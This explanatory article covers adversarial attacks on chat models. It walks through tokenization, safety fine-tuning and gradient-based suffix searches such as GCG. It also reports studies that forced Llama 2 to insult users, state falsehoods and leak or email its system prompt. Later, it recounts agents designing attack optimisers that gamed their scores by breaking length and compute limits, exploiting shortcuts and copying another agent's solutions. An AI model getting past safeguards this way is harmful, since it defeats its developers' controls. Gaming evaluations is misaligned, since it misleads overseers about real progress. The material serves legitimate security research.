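# Adversarial Suffixes, Glitch Tokens and the Reliability of Safety Fine-Tuning in Language Models

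## Tokens, chat models and safety fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Companies turn such models into chat assistants through further training. One part of that training, safety fine-tuning, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It mostly works for ordinary requests but is less reliable against adversarial inputs, which are built to make a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Some adversarial inputs are plain English. Others are strings of word fragments, brackets and stray foreign characters that mean nothing to a person, and a computer program finds them by optimisation. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used such strings in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* to make a safety-trained chat model swear at its user, repeat its confidential instructions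 and recite a fixed list of random numbers. Some of the strings contained glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly, often because they were rare in its training data.

To see how a string like that can have any effect, it helps to follow one harmless message through a chat model.

### From text to tokens

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, symbols or single bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words.

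The method starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Sennrich and colleagues printed a short program with a toy list of four words: "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The pair "e" and "s" appears in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. Two other pairs tie with it, and the program takes the one it met first. The first five merges come out like this:

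| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end mark | 9 | est, at the end of a word |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The list contains ten different letters, so with the end mark and the five merges the vocabulary has 16 entries. The tokenizer can now encode "lowest", which was not in the list. It splits the word into letters, applies the merges in order and produces two tokens, "low" and "est". This is the word's canonical tokenization. Seven single-character tokens would spell the same word, but the tokenizer never produces that sequence. An optimiser that works directly on token numbers can produce such sequences, and Geiping and colleagues had to account for this.

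The toy vocabulary also has an unused entry, "es", because every "es" in the list has become part of an "est". Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing in their German and English data, where "safeguar" remained in the vocabulary although every occurrence had become part of "safeguard". Such entries seldom or never appear in a model's tokenized training data, and some of them become glitch tokens.

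Real vocabularies are much larger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the byte-pair tokenizer for these two models, which anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens. In a vocabulary of that size, most common English words have their own token.

### One sequence for every speaker

The developer has usually written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation with the user. The model also needs a marker showing where its own turn begins. A chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and writes them out as one sequence, separated by special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure. In a typical template, the prime-number question sits between a token that opens the user's turn and a token that closes it, followed by a token that opens the assistant's turn.

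*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many people use to run open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". If the template omits the token that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The guide also compares two chat models that were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different tokens to mark the turns. Each would do drastically worse with the wrong tokens, because a model learns what these tokens mean during fine-tuning.

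So a chat model learns the boundaries between speakers, but nothing enforces them. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine cannot run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation. A model only predicts the next token, and every earlier token affects that prediction, whoever wrote it.

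Developers try to teach the distinction instead. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI ranked the roles, with the system prompt at the top, then the developer, the user, the assistant and the output of tools. It collected examples in which messages from different roles conflict, and trained the models to obey the message from the higher role. Models learn to do this to varying degrees, and both gpt-oss models generally did worse on tests of it than o4-mini, an OpenAI model available only as a service.

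Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this more directly in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each role and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a token. Because the passages never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put user messages from real conversations inside the markers for tool output, the role that carries retrieved material such as web pages. Across four open models, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool" no more than 20%, so the style of the text outweighed its label. These models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a probe shows what a classifier can detect in a network, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. The results are still what one would expect if models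 separate roles only by learned habit.

### From tokens to a reply

Inside the model, each token number selects an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted to represent that token. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 1,024 numbers in each embedding and 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions in the sequence, a second step transforms the result, and the layer adds the outputs of both steps to its input. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic in full.

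After the last layer, the model has a vector x for the final position. Each token w in the vocabulary has its own vector e, and the dot product e · x is the token's score. The probability that w comes next is proportional to exp(e · x), so if "Two" scores 9 and "The" scores 7, "Two" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks the special token that ends a reply. The reply "Two." takes three picks: the word, the full stop and the end token. If their probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%.

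An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every possible reply has some probability after every possible prompt, though for most replies it is extremely small. Each token's probability also depends on all the tokens before it. Someone who controls part of the prompt can therefore search for tokens that make a chosen reply likely.

### What safety fine-tuning changes

Before fine-tuning a model, developers pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including insults and dangerous instructions, because its training data contained text of that kind. Developers can filter some of this text out before pretraining, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity material for gpt-oss. They then use fine-tuning to address the harmful text the model can still produce.

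In the first, supervised stage, people write prompts together with the replies they would like to see, and training raises the probability of those replies token by token. *Llama 2* (2023) describes this stage for Meta's model family of that name, which Geiping and colleagues later attacked. Meta set aside millions of examples from other sources in favour of better ones from its own annotators, and stopped collecting at 27,540. In one example, the prompt is a request for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator declines and suggests constructive feedback. A special token separates each prompt from its answer, and only the answer tokens count towards the error that training reduces, so the model practises writing replies but not the user's prompts.

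The next stage uses human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score. The difference between two replies' scores represents the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Reinforcement learning then trained the chat model to produce replies with high scores. The datasets were small compared with those used in pretraining, with about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For *Llama 2*, Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness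 and safety, since the two goals sometimes conflict.

The objective in the last step shows what kind of change this is. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, r for the reward, π₀ for the model after supervised training and π for the model in training. Ouyang and colleagues maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

together with a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary pretraining text. The part with β is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it, the model could learn to exploit errors in the reward model. If one ignores the pretraining term, the best solution has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose that a refusal and a harmful answer start out equally likely and are the only two options, and that the refusal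 earns a reward higher by 3β. The refusal then becomes exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the harmful answer, which is roughly 95% against 5%. No reward that is a finite number can bring the 5% to zero.

Actual training only approximates this solution, but it also has no step that deletes anything. Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside a network by training GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic language. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse texts, without a reward model. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights had barely changed, and the parts of the network that promote toxic words were still there. Training had shifted the activity around them so that they activated less often. The paper describes the abilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed".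 GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and swearing is a simpler matter than refusing a dangerous request, so the result shows how fine-tuning can work but doesn't prove that it always works this way.

### Kinds of attack

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Attackers with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. Attackers with black-box access see only the model's replies. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes their usual workaround, which is to build a stand-in model, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the original. Some attackers have intermediate access, such as knowing the weights from before fine-tuning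 but not the final ones.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and the user is normally the attacker. In prompt injection, the user may be the victim, because someone hides instructions in material the model will read to divert it from the user's task. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and one contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Either attack can consist of ordinary sentences or use an adversarial suffix, a string of optimised tokens that the attacker adds after a request.

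Adversarial inputs are older than chat models. Researchers had studied them in spam filtering, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts, well before two groups independently found them in image recognition. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients to alter a sample until a trained classifier mislabelled it. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises one of the 2013 experiments, which produced a handwritten digit that any person would read as a 3 but the classifier reliably took for a 7. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) showed that neural networks have the same weakness and that the changes can be too small to see. Many defences followed, but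 Shayegani and colleagues report that they were of limited use once attackers adapted to them. Text was harder to attack, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but must either replace a token or leave it alone. Early optimisers had little success against chat models until 2023, when Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that swaps one token at a time, reliably found strings that worked.

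An altered image can at worst make a digit classifier output the wrong digit, but a chat model can output any string of tokens, and other software may act on it. Geiping and colleagues imagine an assistant that reads and answers email, which a malicious message could cause to copy the whole inbox to the sender and then delete the evidence. They therefore thought jailbreaks too narrow a topic, and asked whether anyone can confine a language model at all, or whether users who can type anything can coerce it into any behaviour it is technically capable of.

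## How an optimiser finds an adversarial input

A search needs a number that shows how close each string comes to working. To define one, Geiping and colleagues split the sequence the model reads into four parts. The first context, c₁, holds everything before the attack, such as the system prompt and the special token that opens the user's turn. The attack, x, follows and consists of n tokens that the attacker can choose freely from an allowed set. The second context, c₂, comes after the attack and often contains only the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. The target, t, comes last and is the reply the attacker wants.

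The number is the loss, and lower is better for the attacker. It is usually the negative log probability of the target:

L = −log p(t | c₁, x, c₂)

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the loss is a sum with one term per target token. For the reply "Two." in the earlier example, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.38. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to give the reply, and a loss of 10 means a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The attacker already knows the target, so one run of the sequence through the network (a forward pass) scores all the target's tokens without the model having to generate anything.

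A string that works in one conversation may fail in the next. Geiping and colleagues therefore look for the x that minimises the average loss over a whole distribution C of contexts and targets:

x* = argmin over x of E[L(c₁, x, c₂, t)], with c₁, c₂ and t drawn from C

C might be a collection of system prompts or of user questions. The target can vary with the context. For example, if the aim is to make a model repeat its instructions, the target for each system prompt is that prompt itself. At each step of the search, the team drew 8 to 32 examples from C and averaged the loss over them. They used the same examples for every candidate string in a step, because otherwise a string could get a lower loss just from easier examples. The team then tested the final string on examples that the search had not used.

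The attacker also has to choose a target output, and the choice is less obvious for a jailbreak than when the goal is a fixed string. A harmful request has many possible answers, and forcing a particular one is needlessly hard. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, targeted only the opening of the reply, a short phrase that agrees and restates the request. A model that starts this way usually goes on to answer. Targeting only the first word would be risky, because the search might find a string that changes the subject and makes the model agree to answer a harmless question instead. Geiping and colleagues had a similar problem with a different loss, which rewarded strings that made a list of standard refusals unlikely. Llama 2 still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English that matched none of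 the refusals on the list.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings of 20 tokens, which is far too many to try. An optimiser could instead start from any string, try every way of replacing one token, keep the best result and repeat, but each step would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 forward passes. GCG uses gradients to estimate which replacements are worth trying.

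Nobody can change a token number slightly, so it has no gradient. GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the token's own place. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings picks out the token's embedding. The mathematics still works if the entries take values between 0 and 1, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which proposes a refinement of GCG, spells out what this gradient is. For token v at a given position, it is the dot product

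g(v) = ∇L · e(v)

where e(v) is the embedding of v and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now in that position. The estimated change in loss from replacing token a with token b is g(b) − g(a). One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, yield estimates for all 640,000 replacements.

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step of GCG runs as follows:

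1. Compute the gradient for every vocabulary entry at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Make 512 candidates. For each one, copy the current string, choose a position at random and insert a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on each candidate to get its true loss.
5. Take the candidate with the lowest loss as the new string.

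A run of 500 steps takes 500 gradient computations and 256,000 forward passes to evaluate the candidates. At each step, the algorithm moves to the best candidate even if it is worse than the current string, so the loss can go up from one step to the next.

The fourth step takes nearly all the computation, and the method depends on it because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while replacing a token is a large change. A toy example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, there is one position to fill, and the loss for an embedding (p, q) is 0.5 + (p − 1)² + (q − 1)². The current token, A, has the embedding (0, 0), where the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (−2, −2).

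| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 8% |
| B | (3, 1) | −8 | 4.5 | 1% |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −3 | 0.75 | 47% |
| D | (0.5, 0) | −1 | 1.75 | 17% |
| E | (−1, 0) | +2 | 5.5 | 0.4% |

The estimated change in loss for B is (−2 × 3) + (−2 × 1) = −8. That would bring the loss down to −5.5, which is impossible for a negative log probability. The true loss rises to 4.5, because B's embedding lies well past the low point at (1, 1). If GCG shortlists the three tokens with the best estimates, it computes the true loss for B, C and D and keeps C, which has the lowest.

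B ranks first because a dot product depends on the length of a step as well as its direction. *TAO-Attack* identifies this as a weakness of GCG, because a long step in a mediocre direction can outrank a shorter one in a better direction. Its method selects tokens by direction first and then considers step length. In the toy example, the step to C is about 18 degrees off the direction of steepest descent and the step to B is about 27 degrees off, so C would come first.

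### Earlier searches and their limits

Most of GCG's parts are older than chat models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one-hot gradients to attack a news classifier that read text letter by letter. Changing one letter in an article about Soweto's hundredth birthday switched the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. To combine several changes, the attack used a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions (here, ten) instead of only the best one. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence were counted.

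Those changes were specific to each article, but in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for a single sequence of tokens that would work on any input from a dataset, the same idea as averaging over contexts. On a test of how two sentences relate logically, their triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on cases where one sentence follows from the other. Other triggers led GPT-2 to write racist text after openings that had nothing to do with race.

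*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the technique to a harmless problem, finding prompts that elicit what a model knows. It is GCG's closest predecessor, and like GCG it shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates. But AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step and tries replacements only there, while GCG tries candidates at positions throughout the suffix. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it mattered.

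Before GCG, it was hard to tell whether chat models resisted such attacks or the attacks were just poor. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found a way to tell in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They first tried two existing optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. Each optimiser could set 30 tokens to try to make Vicuna produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%.

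They then built tests that were certain to have a solution. After the word "Barack", a model nearly always continues with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely. The team tried huge numbers of short openings on GPT-2 and collected cases like this, where an opening produced a rare next token. An optimiser then had to find any opening that produced the same token. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the two optimisers still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

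So the failed attacks on Vicuna were weak evidence that it was safe. Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, where an attacker can adjust pixels gradually, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text optimiser could break text-only models too. Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published GCG the following month.

### What GCG achieved with full access

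Zou and colleagues tested GCG on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. They wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and 500 harmful requests. An attack on a string succeeds only if the model outputs that exact string. An attack on a request succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which can be a matter of human judgement. For attacks on individual strings and requests, they used the first 100 of each. Each optimiser adjusted 20 tokens over 500 steps.

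Zou and colleagues also made suffixes meant to work on many requests. For these, GCG scales the gradients from several requests so that no request dominates, then adds up the gradients and the losses. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. They found that this worked better than using every request from the start. They optimised each shared suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

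| Attack success rate | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One request with its own suffix | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| New requests with a shared suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

GBDA and another older method, PEZ, never got either model to produce an exact target string, and they succeeded at most 11% of the time on the other tasks. AutoPrompt was already nearly as good as GCG at jailbreaking Vicuna. GCG's lead was larger on harder problems, when the target was an exact string or the model was Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily for safety.

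In the last row, a shared suffix surprisingly did better against Llama 2 than suffixes made for one request each. But the 84% comes from a single optimised string, while the 56% summarises 100 separate runs, some of which got stuck. One good string can therefore make the optimiser look more reliable than it is. The exact-string results are better evidence of control over a model's output, because scoring them doesn't depend on how lenient a judge is. Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on commercial models, with mixed results.

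### Which tokens the search may use

The set of allowed tokens can be smaller than the whole vocabulary. Of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, Geiping and colleagues count 25,420 that consist only of ASCII characters, the unaccented letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard. Their other sets include 6,090 non-Latin tokens, 1,582 tokens without any letters, 700 Chinese tokens, 94 single characters and 64 invisible tokens. An attacker can use a restricted set to mislead people, for instance with a message in a script that the victim can't read. Restricted sets can also help researchers find out what an attack needs. For example, a jailbreak made only of punctuation marks would show that persuasive wording isn't necessary.

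Even when an optimiser can use only tokens without letters, it can choose from about 10⁶⁴ strings of twenty tokens. Geiping and colleagues generally found attacks that worked in restricted sets like this. For small sets, they cut the number of candidate tokens at each position from 256 to half the size of the set. The optimisers performed poorly with the invisible tokens and with a set of 48 tokens that print stacked accent marks. Those failures may be due to weak search rather than a safe model, as the tests on GPT-2 had shown for earlier methods.

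The tokenizer imposes another restriction. An optimiser might put the tokens "lo" and "w" next to each other, but when somebody types "low" into a chat service, the toy tokenizer from the previous section produces a single token. The model then receives a sequence that the optimiser never scored, and the attack may stop working.

The usual remedy is to turn each candidate into text, tokenize the text again and compare the two sequences. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GCG as discarding candidates whose tokens change, unless every candidate's do. Restricting the search to ASCII tokens makes mismatches rarer, which is one reason Geiping and colleagues often did so. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can skip the check and feed in token numbers directly. The resulting success rates may be higher than an attacker who can only type would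 achieve.

### Methods after GCG

GCG is slow. If each candidate is tested in 8 to 32 contexts, each step takes 4,096 to 16,384 evaluations. Geiping and colleagues saved time by storing the model's intermediate results for the fixed tokens before the attack, and by spreading the work over several graphics cards. This let them attack a 7-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware. Other researchers changed the algorithm. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design attack algorithms, collects 33 methods from 2019 to 2026, including GCG and its predecessors. It classes 21 of them as discrete coordinate search, 8 as continuous relaxation and 4 as gradient-free.

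The coordinate searches keep GCG's basic loop but are designed to make each step more effective. MAC averages the gradient over several steps, so that one unusual gradient has less influence. MC-GCG combines several promising swaps instead of making one at a time. *Mask-GCG* (2025) learns which tokens in a suffix matter and drops some of the rest. It cut the running time by 16.8% on average without lowering the success rate. It could remove only about 7.5% of the tokens, so most tokens in an optimised suffix seem to contribute something, even if they look random.

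In a continuous relaxation, a position can hold a blend of many tokens while the search is running. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, give every token v at a position an adjustable score φ(v), and compute its share of the blend as

share of v ∝ exp((φ(v) + noise) / τ)

The model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these shares. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust all the scores at every position together, without testing hundreds of candidates. The temperature τ controls how mixed the blend is. Without noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have shares of 62% and 38% at τ = 2, but at τ = 0.1 the first token has more than 99.99%. The search starts with a high τ and gradually lowers it so that each blend turns into a single token, then picks the token with the highest score at each position. If the blends are still mixed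 at the end, replacing them with real tokens can ruin the attack. Researchers call this loss of quality the projection gap.

Cakar and colleagues report that their version, Soft-GCG, took about 2.5 minutes on Llama 2, against 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, and had a higher success rate. The success rate is weaker evidence than the speed, because the team counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In another experiment in the paper, which used different requests, harmful requests with no attack had a 39% success rate by this measure but 0% according to two safety classifiers. Soft-GCG also did worse on larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family, falling from 58% with 1 billion parameters to 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. Better safety training could explain this, but so could a less effective search. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so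 the search has about eight times as many scores to adjust at each position as in Llama 2.

Gradient-free methods need only the model's outputs. Some are genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine strings and keep the best, and others make random substitutions and check whether the target became more likely. Geiping and colleagues note that these methods are not always as powerful as gradient-based ones, but that an attacker can use them directly on a black-box model that allows enough queries. Some attacks use a second language model to write the candidate prompts, often in plain English.

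Most of these searches rely on a lower loss meaning a better attack, which holds reasonably well when a model writes one token after another. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tried GCG on LLaDA, a model that fills in many tokens at once in random order. Their suffixes mostly failed, and in one set of ten altered prompts, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. The study was small, with at most 60 steps per attack, so attempts with more compute may turn out differently.

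### Letting agents design the optimiser

Comparing these methods is difficult because papers use different models, budgets and definitions of success. *Claudini* compared them under the same conditions, then tested whether an AI agent could improve on them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, received the code and results of all 33 methods and a script that scored new ones. It read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser to search for adversarial strings, ran it on a graphics card, checked the score and started again.

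Each algorithm had to find 15 input tokens that would make a model output a target of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. There was no system prompt or harmful request. A random target has no meaning that an attack could exploit, so the score reflects only how well the algorithm searches. Each attack was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough for nearly 300,000 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model and close to what a standard GCG run uses. The agent ran 100 experiments, starting on Qwen 2.5 and moving to Llama 2 and then to Gemma whenever progress stalled.

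Published methods often run with their default settings, which would make them easy to beat, so the team gave each of the 25 best 100 trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically. The agent's sixth version already had a lower loss on the training targets than the best of all 2,500 trials. The next table shows losses on targets that neither the agent nor Optuna had used, for five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. ADC is a continuous relaxation that the agent built on, I-GCG is a refined version of GCG, and v82 is one of two agent-designed methods that tied for the lowest average.

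| Algorithm | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

*Claudini*'s pseudocode averages the loss over the ten target tokens. If the table does the same, a loss of 0.27 means the model gives each target token a probability of about 76% on average, while 2.24 means about 11%. This is a large improvement on Qwen 2.5. The one on Llama 3 is in a way more impressive, because the agent never worked on that model.

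The agent's methods are the best on average, but their results on Llama 2 are much weaker. The agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on this model, yet plain GCG, an algorithm from 2023, had the lowest loss of any method there when its settings were tuned, and v82 did worse than GCG with its default settings. On Gemma 2, nothing beat the untuned ADC. Results varied a lot from target to target, with a standard deviation of 2.2 for v82 on Llama 2, so small differences in the table mean little. The tuned baselines were also at a disadvantage outside Qwen 2.5, because Optuna had tuned them on that model alone.

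Tuning alone cut GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the 3.23 of the best untuned method in the collection. Some of the progress reported since GCG may therefore come from better settings. The test is not entirely fair to the later methods, since the team removed parts designed specifically for jailbreaks, such as penalties for refusals. *Claudini* recommends comparing any new attack with tuned versions of the old ones.

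Most of the agent's gains came from recombining published ideas and adjusting their settings. Its breakthrough on Qwen 2.5 combined ADC with a trick from I-GCG that weakens the gradient at certain points inside each layer. The agent later merged this combination with another variant of ADC and tried 46 variations of the settings, of which v82 was the best. A separate run with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced the same combination. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random.

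The agents also depended heavily on the library of 33 methods. When Claude started with GCG alone, its best training loss on Qwen 2.5 was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Even in the restricted run, some of Claude's progress came from a published method it found on the internet. The team suspects that its set-up limited the agents, because they could only test complete attacks and couldn't easily explore half-formed ideas. The resulting methods were still general enough to work on a model that Meta had hardened against prompt injection.

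The agents sometimes raised their scores without improving the algorithm. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that exploited the input being longer than the target, and the team told it to stop using the shortcut. The clearest case was a separate run in which Claude designed attacks on a safety classifier. After about 95 versions, it had run out of real improvements. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried one random starting point after another, and started new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones, which got around the limit on computation. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but these versions did not work well on requests outside the training set. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent using the same graphics cards, looked up its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

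## What optimised inputs made Llama 2 do

Geiping and colleagues focused on applying an existing optimiser, GCG, to new goals rather than on building a better one. They ran it for 500 to 3,000 steps per attack, usually against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. They also gave the model Meta's system prompt calling for safe and honest answers. Meta had recently dropped this prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, but that caution suited the experiment. The results date from February 2024 and concern a model from 2023, so on their own they are weak evidence about current systems. For some of the goals, though, later studies have measured similar attacks on newer models.

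Geiping and colleagues calculated attack success rate (ASR) by sampling 50 replies to each attack, measuring how much of the target text each reply reproduced, and averaging the 50 scores. An ASR of 50% could therefore mean that half the replies contained the whole target and the rest none of it, or that every reply contained half. An ASR of 100% means all 50 replies contained the whole target. In many other papers, ASR is the share of attempts that work.

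### Fixed replies

The simplest goal was a fixed string of 15 randomly chosen digits. Fine-tuning had taught Llama 2 to begin a reply by agreeing or refusing, so it had almost no chance of producing these digits on its own. An attack of 256 ASCII tokens made it produce them every time, an ASR of 100%. An attack on the 70-billion-parameter version, which is ten times larger, also reached 100%. On the smaller model, attacks without any letters and attacks made of non-Latin tokens were just as successful. When the optimiser could use only single characters, the ASR was 31.05%.

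Safety training may never have dealt with anything like harmless strings of digits, but it did deal with profanity. Llama 2 normally answers an insult politely, but attacks of 8 or 16 tokens made it open its reply with a two-word insult. The best strings had an ASR of 100%, and a weaker one had 26.89%. The insult was much shorter than the 15-digit target, which partly explains why so few tokens were enough. Some of the strings also contained the insult or a misspelling of it, so the model was to some extent copying its input.

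Llama 2 also normally corrects false statements. Under attack, it stated that Dwight Schrute, a character in the sitcom *The Office*, was president of the United States, and elaborated on the claim. The ASR was 83.18%. A far longer attack made the model recite much of the paper's abstract, with an ASR of 62.27%. Other optimised inputs jailbroke the model, including some in which the harmful request did not appear in readable form.

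### Hidden instructions and training data

Many companies want to keep their system prompts secret because competitors could use them to copy the product. Geiping and colleagues added an instruction to Llama 2's system prompt never to reveal it, then searched for a single string that would make the model repeat whatever system prompt it had. On system prompts not used in the search, the ASR was 90.40%, meaning the model repeated about nine tenths of the hidden text on average. When the model also had to call a simulated email tool and send the prompt to the attacker, the ASR was 54.70%.

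On another collection of system prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 63.33% to 82.34%, depending on the string. Strings of non-Latin tokens or of tokens without letters worked better than ASCII strings. The attack was less effective when the optimiser could use only English words, or when the team removed brackets and other tokens typical of code.

System prompts have since grown longer and more complicated. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects extraction attacks. They sorted 150 system prompts into five levels, from simple role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens with tool definitions and safety rules. An existing attack recovered less as the prompts became more complex, and also when the user could see only the final answer, not the model's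 reasoning or tool calls, as is common with agents. Their own method recovered more than the older ones from GPT-4o and from six agents that operate phones, websites and computers.

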